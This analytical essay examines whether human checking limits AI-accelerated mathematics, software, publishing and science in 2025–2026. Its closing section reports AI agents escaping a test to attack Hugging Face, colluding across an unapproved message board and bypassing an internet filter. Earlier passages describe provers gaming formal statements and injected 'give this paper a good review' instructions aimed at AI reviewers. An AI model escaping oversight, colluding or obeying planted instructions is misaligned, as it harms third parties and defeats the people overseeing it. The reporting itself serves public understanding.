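To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts from a = k + k and b = m + m, and gives k + m as the number whose double is a + b. A small program called the kernel then confirms that (k + m) + (k + m) equals a + b, applying one rule at a time. Proofs of famous conjectures can run to a million lines, but they consist of steps like these. They also use Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

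The kernel rejects any proof with a false step, whoever wrote it, which is useful when the author is a machine that may exploit any loophole. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the machine could prove a statement that only resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conjecture itself as an assumption. They guard against these loopholes with a separate program, Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel. They still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which Comparator runs.

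No such program can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 5 equals 0, so a careless formula can turn a hard question into an easy one. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One problem involved the "density" of a set, which could mean three things. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third case remains open. The kernel checked both proofs correctly, but somebody had to decide which meaning Erdős intended.

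A formal proof also does not show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom (not the Bloom who studied research productivity), who runs the website listing the problems, did not know about. Lean proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because nobody disputed that the results were true.

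Credit for earlier work raises a similar difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one expert, Fournier-Facio, complained that the company's announcement left out two recent papers in which people had made progress on one of the problems. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper itself.

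### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Companies usually announce the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail to solve. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

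OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. At $300 an attempt, each solution cost about $10,000. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which brought total spending to over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five. Most of the remaining conjectures were still unsolved after two to five attempts each. The scores may understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean.

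The design needed very little human checking. Comparator accepted proofs from only three of the 340 attempts in the main test, including one that went over budget, and nobody had to read the other 337. Bloom had to check the accuracy of only the 18 formal statements that software had translated for the benchmark, since the other 50 came from an existing library. This check needs doing only once, however many models try the problems.

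First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, accepted proofs in ordinary language. It needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions from four AI systems, and would need referees again for each new system. But the referees could also judge whether a proof was new and clearly written, which a kernel cannot.

Astra's best-known solution is to a problem that Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the example, the largest number is 8, which is half of 2⁴. People had found sets in which the fraction was 0.22, and Astra disproved Erdős's idea by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

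Bloom could be sure that the proof was correct before he understood it. While working through it, he recast the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this more natural. He and Adamczewski write that the proofs have not yet been properly "digested", and regard their own summaries as placeholders until experts write full papers.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a stronger, unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of computing by its most expensive chatbot service.

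Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63 per cent of the 372 groups of results and solutions to special cases in another 27 per cent. Only 42 per cent had a complete Lean proof. Somebody would have to read the arguments for the remaining groups, of which there were more than 200. Even for the groups with complete Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Institute for Advanced Study's advisory group on mathematics and AI, which OpenAI had consulted about how to publish, did not endorse the findings.

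Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a wrong sign invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. The low count of three withdrawals out of 722 covers only the errors found in the first days, when hardly anyone could have read much of the material.

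Refereeing the 722 manuscripts at First Proof's rate would take about 555 referees. Many of the texts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, partly because people began checking the work only after publication.

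By 29 October, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved, many of them through OpenAI's manuscripts. The count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it is not comparable with Astra's two out of 68. It does show that the conjectures' difficulty prevented solutions on this scale for only a few weeks.

### What mathematicians have confirmed since

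The largest claims of late 2026 have gone through very different amounts of human checking.

| Claim | What a machine has checked | What people have established |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid motion can break down (the Navier–Stokes problem), 8 September | A complete Lean proof | The Lean proof probably solves the problem, but it differs from the written paper |
| The 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the groups of results | Three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
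| Yang–Mills theory exists, 26 October | A Lean proof of about a million lines | The formal statement is the right one, in the judgement of five physicists |
| VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute, 23 November | Lean proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic | No complete human review on record |

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a written proof and a computer-checked version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the written proof does not explain the one the computer checked.

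OpenAI appointed a committee of five outside physicists to check the Yang–Mills proof. The proof concerns whether a theory that physicists already use rests on consistent mathematics, and it covers only half of the prize problem. On 10 November, two weeks after the announcement, the committee declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the question, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had not released the written proof when the committee gave its verdict, so other mathematicians could not try to understand it.

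The VP ≠ VNP proofs have had the most thorough machine checking. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written proof checkers, so an error in any one of them is much less worrying. OpenAI and Anthropic also proved the conjecture independently, which is reassuring too.

Translating results into formal language, one of the steps that DeBardeleben expected to stay slow, has turned out to be quick. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Expert review has become shorter where a Lean proof exists, because reading a statement takes far less time than reading a proof. Absorbing the results into mathematics is the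 slow step. Nearly two months after the Navier–Stokes release, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

People who read AI output can also find things that the instructions did not ask for. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing a *New Scientist* report of 4 December, describes an OpenAI proof about the minimum size of certain computer circuits. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that the proof also settled a harder problem than the one the model had worked on. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed this, because Lean verifies only the statement attached to a proof.

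### More code for the same readers

Programmers have long been able to check code automatically by running it and by running tests they wrote. Companies also have a colleague read each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. The earlier evidence from Faros AI suggested that some step after writing the code held up delivery, but didn't show which one. A study of a single company now describes this review in detail.

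In June 2025 the company's technical head told several hundred engineers to each use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

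AI caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output about 1.5 times. Output rose 12 per cent when developers adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. The median code change nearly doubled in size, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

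Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The next table applies the reported shares to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
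| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on human attention. Work kept moving because the company let most of it through with less scrutiny or none.

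The consequences are hard to see in the company's records. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a repair than a new feature. Either much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary, or the damage takes longer to show. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss untraced defects and code that has become hard to maintain. Reviewing also teaches colleagues how the shared code works, and error counts do not measure the loss of that learning.

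The company is an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In its older code, AI raised output by an estimated 12 per cent or so, too uncertain an effect to distinguish from zero. Thin reviewing also occurs elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, which anyone may contribute to, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Newcomers' AI-assisted pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

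Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect on software output in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Reviewing code, deciding what to build and fitting the parts together probably account for some of the gap. Downloads may also have lagged because users have limited time for new software, which faster reviewing would not change.

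### More papers for the same referees

Academic journals and conferences depend on researchers to review one another's work, usually without pay. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues estimated how much language models increase the number of papers researchers post. They used the wording of abstracts on three preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers before review, to judge when each author had begun writing with a model. Authors then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and over half more on the servers for biology and for social science. Authors choose whether to use a model, so some who did may have been about to publish more anyway.

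The same study found that editors are losing a quick way to sort papers. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be accepted by a journal, but among papers probably written with AI, they were less likely to be. A referee who could once set aside a badly written paper after a page now has to read further to judge its merit.

AI conferences are the most affected. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 15,671 papers in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of 38 per cent. If each paper needs four reviews, that is over 23,000 more reviews than the year before. Many conferences require authors to review, which adds reviewers when the number of authors grows, but not when the same authors each write more papers.

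Organisers have responded by narrowing what they accept and by using AI to review. In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking surveys and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, which left the checking to those journals and conferences. The AAAI conference for 2026 added an AI-written review, without a score, to the human reviews. Such tools are open to manipulation, and Retraction Watch has reported on published papers that contained instructions to AI reviewers, such as "Give this paper a good review".

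Automated review can judge a paper's form more easily than its truth. A Shanghai company's system called FARS wrote 100 short papers on AI in 228 hours. An automated reviewer built at Stanford gave them an average score of 5.05, compared with 4.21 for human submissions to the ICLR conference and 5.39 for the papers ICLR accepted. In Huxiu's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, reports that a colleague in Shanghai thought the FARS papers would rank in the bottom three among six papers by typical doctoral students. Both judgements are weak evidence, since one comes from another AI system and the other is an impression. Neither shows whether the papers' findings could be replicated.

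Journals sometimes miss errors that a computer could find. R&D World describes a study that found 2,810 papers with references to works that do not exist, including 28 reports of clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6 per cent of the papers, and never because of the invented references. A program can look up most references in seconds, but nobody had run one on these papers and acted on the result.

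### Which human step comes next

The three fields can be compared by what a computer settles and what it leaves to people.

| Field | What a computer can settle | What people still have to do | What happened when output grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with a Lean proof | Whether the proof is correct | Confirm the statement, and understand the argument | People accepted results before understanding them |
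| Software | Whether the code runs and passes its tests | Judge whether it does the right thing and will be easy to change | People read a smaller share of it |
| Publishing | Whether references exist and the text is well formed | Judge whether the findings are true and important | Reviewing loads grew, and organisers restricted submissions |

Automatic checking speeds up the whole process most when it replaces the longest human task. It did so in mathematics, where five physicists took two weeks to do the remaining check on a proof of more than a thousand pages. In software, tests replace only part of the reading. A program can pass every test its author thought of and still do the wrong thing, for the same reason that a formal proof can answer the wrong question.

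Whether human understanding limits the growth of mathematics depends on whether people or machines use the results. A Lean proof can use any theorem that Lean's kernel has already accepted, even if nobody knows why it is true, so machines could keep building on one another's work. Violin makers similarly improved their instruments without knowing acoustics. Root.cz reports that many of the results of November 2026 rest on a common framework from the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers in several dimensions. This may be an early case of machine-made results supporting one another.

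People still have to learn those results before they can use them, and, as Mesoudi described, faster invention barely helps if learning stays slow. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding its major results. Better explanations may help more, since a model that can find a proof may also learn to teach it. The 722 manuscripts gave little evidence of that ability, but OpenAI says it will improve the exposition in future releases.

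Confirming a statement, reviewing a program and refereeing a paper all require expert judgement, which people learn by doing the work that AI now does. Zhang gives the example of a doctoral student who used an elegant mathematical method that did not improve the results. The student said he had chosen it because an AI suggested it. Zhang argues that today's experts rely on judgement they acquired earlier, and that students have little reason to develop their own because universities reward output. His evidence is anecdotal, and students could spend the time they save on harder questions. But if he is right, fewer people will be able to check a growing amount of work.

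## Experiments, judgement and deliberate pauses in AI-assisted research, 2025 to 2026

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts laboratory science, where testing an idea usually requires an experiment, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often test a candidate solution as soon as another program has produced it. In those two fields, AI systems have improved on results that stood for decades by generating and scoring large numbers of candidates. Tests in biology are slow and expensive, and each one answers only part of the question. A machine that can check an idea in a second gets 86,400 results a day, while one that relies on a laboratory with room for ten month-long experiments at a time gets 120 a year.

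### Seven hours saved and a longer queue

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied what this means for working scientists, using about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Google and Google DeepMind ran the project with MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fifteen of the 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Google sells some of the tools studied.

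Nearly half of the researchers used some form of AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work. If a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI saves her seven, her old work takes 33 hours and she can do about 21 per cent more in the same week. If a quarter of the saved time goes on checking, she can do about 15 per cent more. The researchers estimated their own savings and were recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI.

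About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A backlog can also grow because money for experiments runs short, and the two causes are hard to separate in a survey. But the answers fit DeBardeleben's example of the materials laboratory, where ten times as many proposals would not lead to a single extra test.

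In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) asked Codreanu how good the hypotheses waiting to be tested were. Codreanu said the study had not looked at their quality, though he suspected many were worth testing. Even if they are, a laboratory that can run no more tests than before gains from a longer list only if somebody can pick out the better ideas.

Codreanu expects AI to help choose among ideas too, perhaps by scoring each one for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how much each score counts, for example when choosing between an easy test of a minor idea and an expensive test of a major one. The survey gives some reason to worry about that choice. Most respondents said AI broadened their research agendas and made them more ambitious, but about half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

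In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study published on 6 November 2026, Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the AI's answers to ask for clarification, checking or changes, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

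That third is a poor measure of how much checking they did, because a follow-up may be only a request for clearer wording, and the chat doesn't record tests that scientists run at the bench.

Companies see even less use for AI in the laboratory. In a survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, while 1 per cent saw it delivering value in the wet lab, where people handle living material and chemicals. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, which reports the survey, also describes a firm rule among drug companies that a person must review anything a model writes before it goes to a regulator.

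Robots might shorten the queue. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, opened a service in March 2026 in which a scientist describes an experiment in plain language and gets an immediate price for running it on automated equipment. But James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that they still need people too.

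Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. The company makes some of the systems that generate those ideas, so it has little reason to play them down.

### What happened to experiments after AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an unusually clean test of what happens when AI takes over one step in a long chain of laboratory work, because everyone received its predictions at once. In July 2021 researchers gained free access to predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Determining one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked about 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, directly or indirectly. That count measures how widely AlphaFold influenced research, but not what scientists found with it that they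 would otherwise have missed.

Hill and Stein (2026) found that laboratories deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at nearly the same rate from 2017 to early 2024. If AlphaFold's predictions could replace experiments, the rate should have fallen. Laboratories were not merely finishing old projects, because more than 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period were based on data collected after AlphaFold's release. Leading journals also kept publishing such structures at about the same rate. These findings come from *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

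Hill and Stein consider two reasons why structural biologists still do experiments. They may prefer to keep doing work they have spent years learning, or experiments may still reveal things that predictions do not. In a comparison they cite, about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold places "very confidently" are wrong by a meaningful distance. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached. Journals' continued interest in experimental structures suggests that the second reason matters, although that interest may also be partly habit.

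AlphaFold made it easier to determine protein structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and reconstruct the protein's shape from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern records how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up. Molecular replacement works around this by using a similar protein, whose shape is already known, as a starting guess. Before AlphaFold, researchers used molecular replacement for just under half of the structures that had no close relative in the archive of known structures. After AlphaFold, that share rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period, more than half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close relative in the archive started from an AlphaFold prediction.

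Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out. AlphaFold added little for those proteins, so Hill and Stein used them as a comparison group. Papers on the function, disease links and other properties of the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to that group. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of their paper, puts the gain at more than 35 per cent by 2024. Hill and Stein found no such rise in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, though their estimates there are noisy and drug companies keep many such tests private. The pattern is still consistent with research in which each step depends on the one before, since biologists who knew a protein's shape still had to find out what it does in a disease before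 a drug company had a reason to target it.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, asked which proteins the experimenters chose. They measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, and compared proteins with higher and lower shares before and after AlphaFold's release.

| Kind of research | What changed after AlphaFold | Study |
|---|---|---|
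| Experimental structures, all proteins | Rate almost unchanged | Hill and Stein |
| Further structures of proteins already in the archive | 64% more for fully covered proteins | Mohnen and Gans |
| First structures of unsolved proteins | No rise | Mohnen and Gans |
| Other basic research on unsolved proteins | 16–25% more than on solved ones | Hill and Stein |
| Early drug tests on unsolved proteins | No detectable change | Hill and Stein |

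Experimenters increasingly studied known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and less often found entirely new folds or the first structure in a protein family. Mohnen and Gans explain that predictions make experiments that would only confirm a protein's basic shape less valuable, but make it easier to do experiments that build on that shape. They also see a longer-term problem, because AlphaFold was trained on experimental structures and its successors will be trained on the ones that laboratories produce now. Laboratories get little credit for exploring remote protein families whose main value is to improve future programs, so too few may do it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar described the same kind of gap between private and common benefit for doctors who rely on AI advice.

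Mohnen and Gans estimate an overall rise in deposits of 41 per cent for fully covered proteins, while the total in Hill and Stein's data is flat. Both can be right, because a comparison between proteins also counts work that moves from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Suppose laboratories deposit 100 structures a year, split evenly between the two groups. If nine deposits move to the well-predicted group, the split becomes 59 to 41. The well-predicted proteins then have 44 per cent more deposits than the others, but the total is still 100.

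However, Hill and Stein's figures do not fit a large shift of this sort. AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins that laboratories chose fell by about a point, whereas such a shift should have raised it. Hill and Stein also cite Qian, who found researchers moving away from well-predicted proteins. The studies therefore disagree about which proteins experimenters moved toward, but neither Hill and Stein nor Mohnen and Gans found that prediction reduced the overall amount of experimental work.

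### An hour spent correcting the question

Google's Co-Scientist is supposed to propose hypotheses about any scientific problem, whereas AlphaFold answers one kind of question. A feature by Elie Dolgin in *Nature* on 24 September 2026 followed one laboratory's attempt to use Co-Scientist. According to Infobae's retelling, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked the system how to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers and that researchers have failed for decades to block. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them.

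Clusters of proteins switch on the gene for MYC, and the laboratory's researchers had been looking for ways to dissolve them. Co-Scientist's remaining proposal was to do the opposite and glue them together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like it.

Before the system read any papers, though, Pertl and Overholt spent almost an hour correcting its interpretation of the question. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug when they were the target, and had treated all such clusters as switching genes on, although some switch them off. Without these corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed a nonexistent problem.

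An hour is far less time than two people would need to read 700 papers. But if the machine had worked a hundred times faster, its night of work would have taken minutes, and by Amdahl's law the human hour would have become the limit. That hour also depended on scarce knowledge. Somebody who did not already understand these clusters would have accepted the machine's restatement of the question and let it work overnight. Pertl had acquired this knowledge by working in a laboratory and was still a student, so it did not take a whole career. Infobae's writer argues that AI will take over the failed experiments and badly labelled data from which students learn to recognise an error. Zhang made a similar argument about doctoral students and mathematical methods.

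Some weeks later Pertl gave the system the same request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added. It returned no viable hypothesis. The earlier, surprising idea had depended on ignoring what it would take to test. One laboratory's experience can't show how often this happens. The second result may have been useful, since it saved a student from starting a project she could not finish.

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems, Co-Scientist and Robin. Robin also suggested follow-up studies that turned up possible new drug targets. Nature Asia reports that both teams designed their systems to work with researchers and expect a scientist always to be involved, and that any treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

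Noah Smith of Noahpinion draws a much more hopeful conclusion from cases like these. He argues that AI removes the years a newcomer spends reaching the frontier, because it can read the whole literature and tell people where the frontier lies. He also expects it to nearly eliminate the wait between an experimental result and a theory that explains it. Max Planck, for instance, took a couple of years to explain the radiation of hot objects, and later physicists took decades to develop modern quantum theory. One of Smith's examples is an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents analysed how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. The team estimated that the same work would have taken people months to a year.

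That project produced a list of leads for further experiments, which would add to a laboratory's queue. Smith's argument is strongest in fields where explaining the data takes longer than collecting them. He accepts that people may still have to do some essential task, probably long-term conceptual thinking, though he would bet against this lasting long.

### How much of AI research do machines do?

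AI research has an advantage over biology because many of its experiments run on a computer. It is also the field whose automation matters most for the growth models, since machines that improve machines could set off the acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define. The companies that know most about how far this automation has gone also sell AI products, so they have a commercial interest in what they report.

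Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Despite these increases, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

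These findings can be reconciled. If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude led took no time, and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require cutting the total time in half. This calculation is simplified, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and people still spend time supervising the work that it leads. Writing code may also have taken only a small share of the total time to begin with, which would explain how Claude could write four-fifths of the code without a comparable gain in speed.

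OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. That figure excludes failed tasks, and a one-line hint counts the same as a long repair. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

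Outside researchers have tested agents on something closer to the whole job of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers that had not yet come out, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the two results and rejected both. Repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

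| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic, about itself |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| OpenAI agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed a person to intervene | Over half | OpenAI, about itself |
| Unpublished research questions on which the original authors accepted the agents' results | 0 of 2 | Kirgis and colleagues, outside the companies |

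Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Both companies have also released stronger models since. But the result is consistent with the companies' own accounts, in which machines do a rapidly growing share of the execution while people choose the questions and judge the answers. If the shortfall is in judgement, Anthropic's index could keep rising for some time before research speeds up.

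### A limit that people choose

People would remove all the human limits described so far if they could. During 2026, AI companies also slowed their own work on purpose because they were no longer sure they could control what their systems did.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, the evaluation organisation, found in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

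OpenAI then announced on 18 August a two-week pause in trial-and-error training of its latest models for deployment, and it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed the filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported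 on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed wider restraint. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

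The July attack shows why people might want deliberate pauses. The agents produced the 70,000 messages around an attack that lasted three days. At ten seconds each, one person would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them, so someone watching such a system in real time can at best look at a sample. A pause gives people time to catch up, and to fix a flaw before a faulty model helps to build the next one. The GPT-6.1 decision suggests that such a checkpoint can work, since tests found a problem and the company did not release the model.

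The main argument against a pause is that it binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic's safety policy had promised to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that the February 2026 version dropped this promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September, but the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

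Critics can also say that a pause delays everything useful that better models would do, but how much it delays depends on what was holding the work up. A laboratory that already has more hypotheses than it can test would lose little by waiting some months for a better hypothesis generator. The loss would be greater in mathematics and programming, where a computer checks much of the output, and in AI research itself. Slowing down therefore delays progress least in sciences such as medicine, whose benefits people most often cite as the reason to hurry, at least while experiments remain the slow step.

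Another objection is that human reviewers may not provide much of a check. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes that reviewers approved without comment roughly doubled as output grew. If the people who oversee AI research come under the same pressure, their approval will slow the work slightly without making it safer. Amodei's evaluators would need time, access, the authority to refuse, and expertise that the companies are also competing to hire.

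So far the pauses have been too short to test either side's argument. Two weeks is less than 4 per cent of a year. The September halt had no fixed end, but OpenAI went on publishing machine-made proofs in October and November, some of which its models may have produced before the halt. A longer halt would also be hard to recognise in the data economists use. If AI progress slowed in 2027, the figures would look much the same whether ideas had become harder to find, chips had run out, or people had decided to wait.
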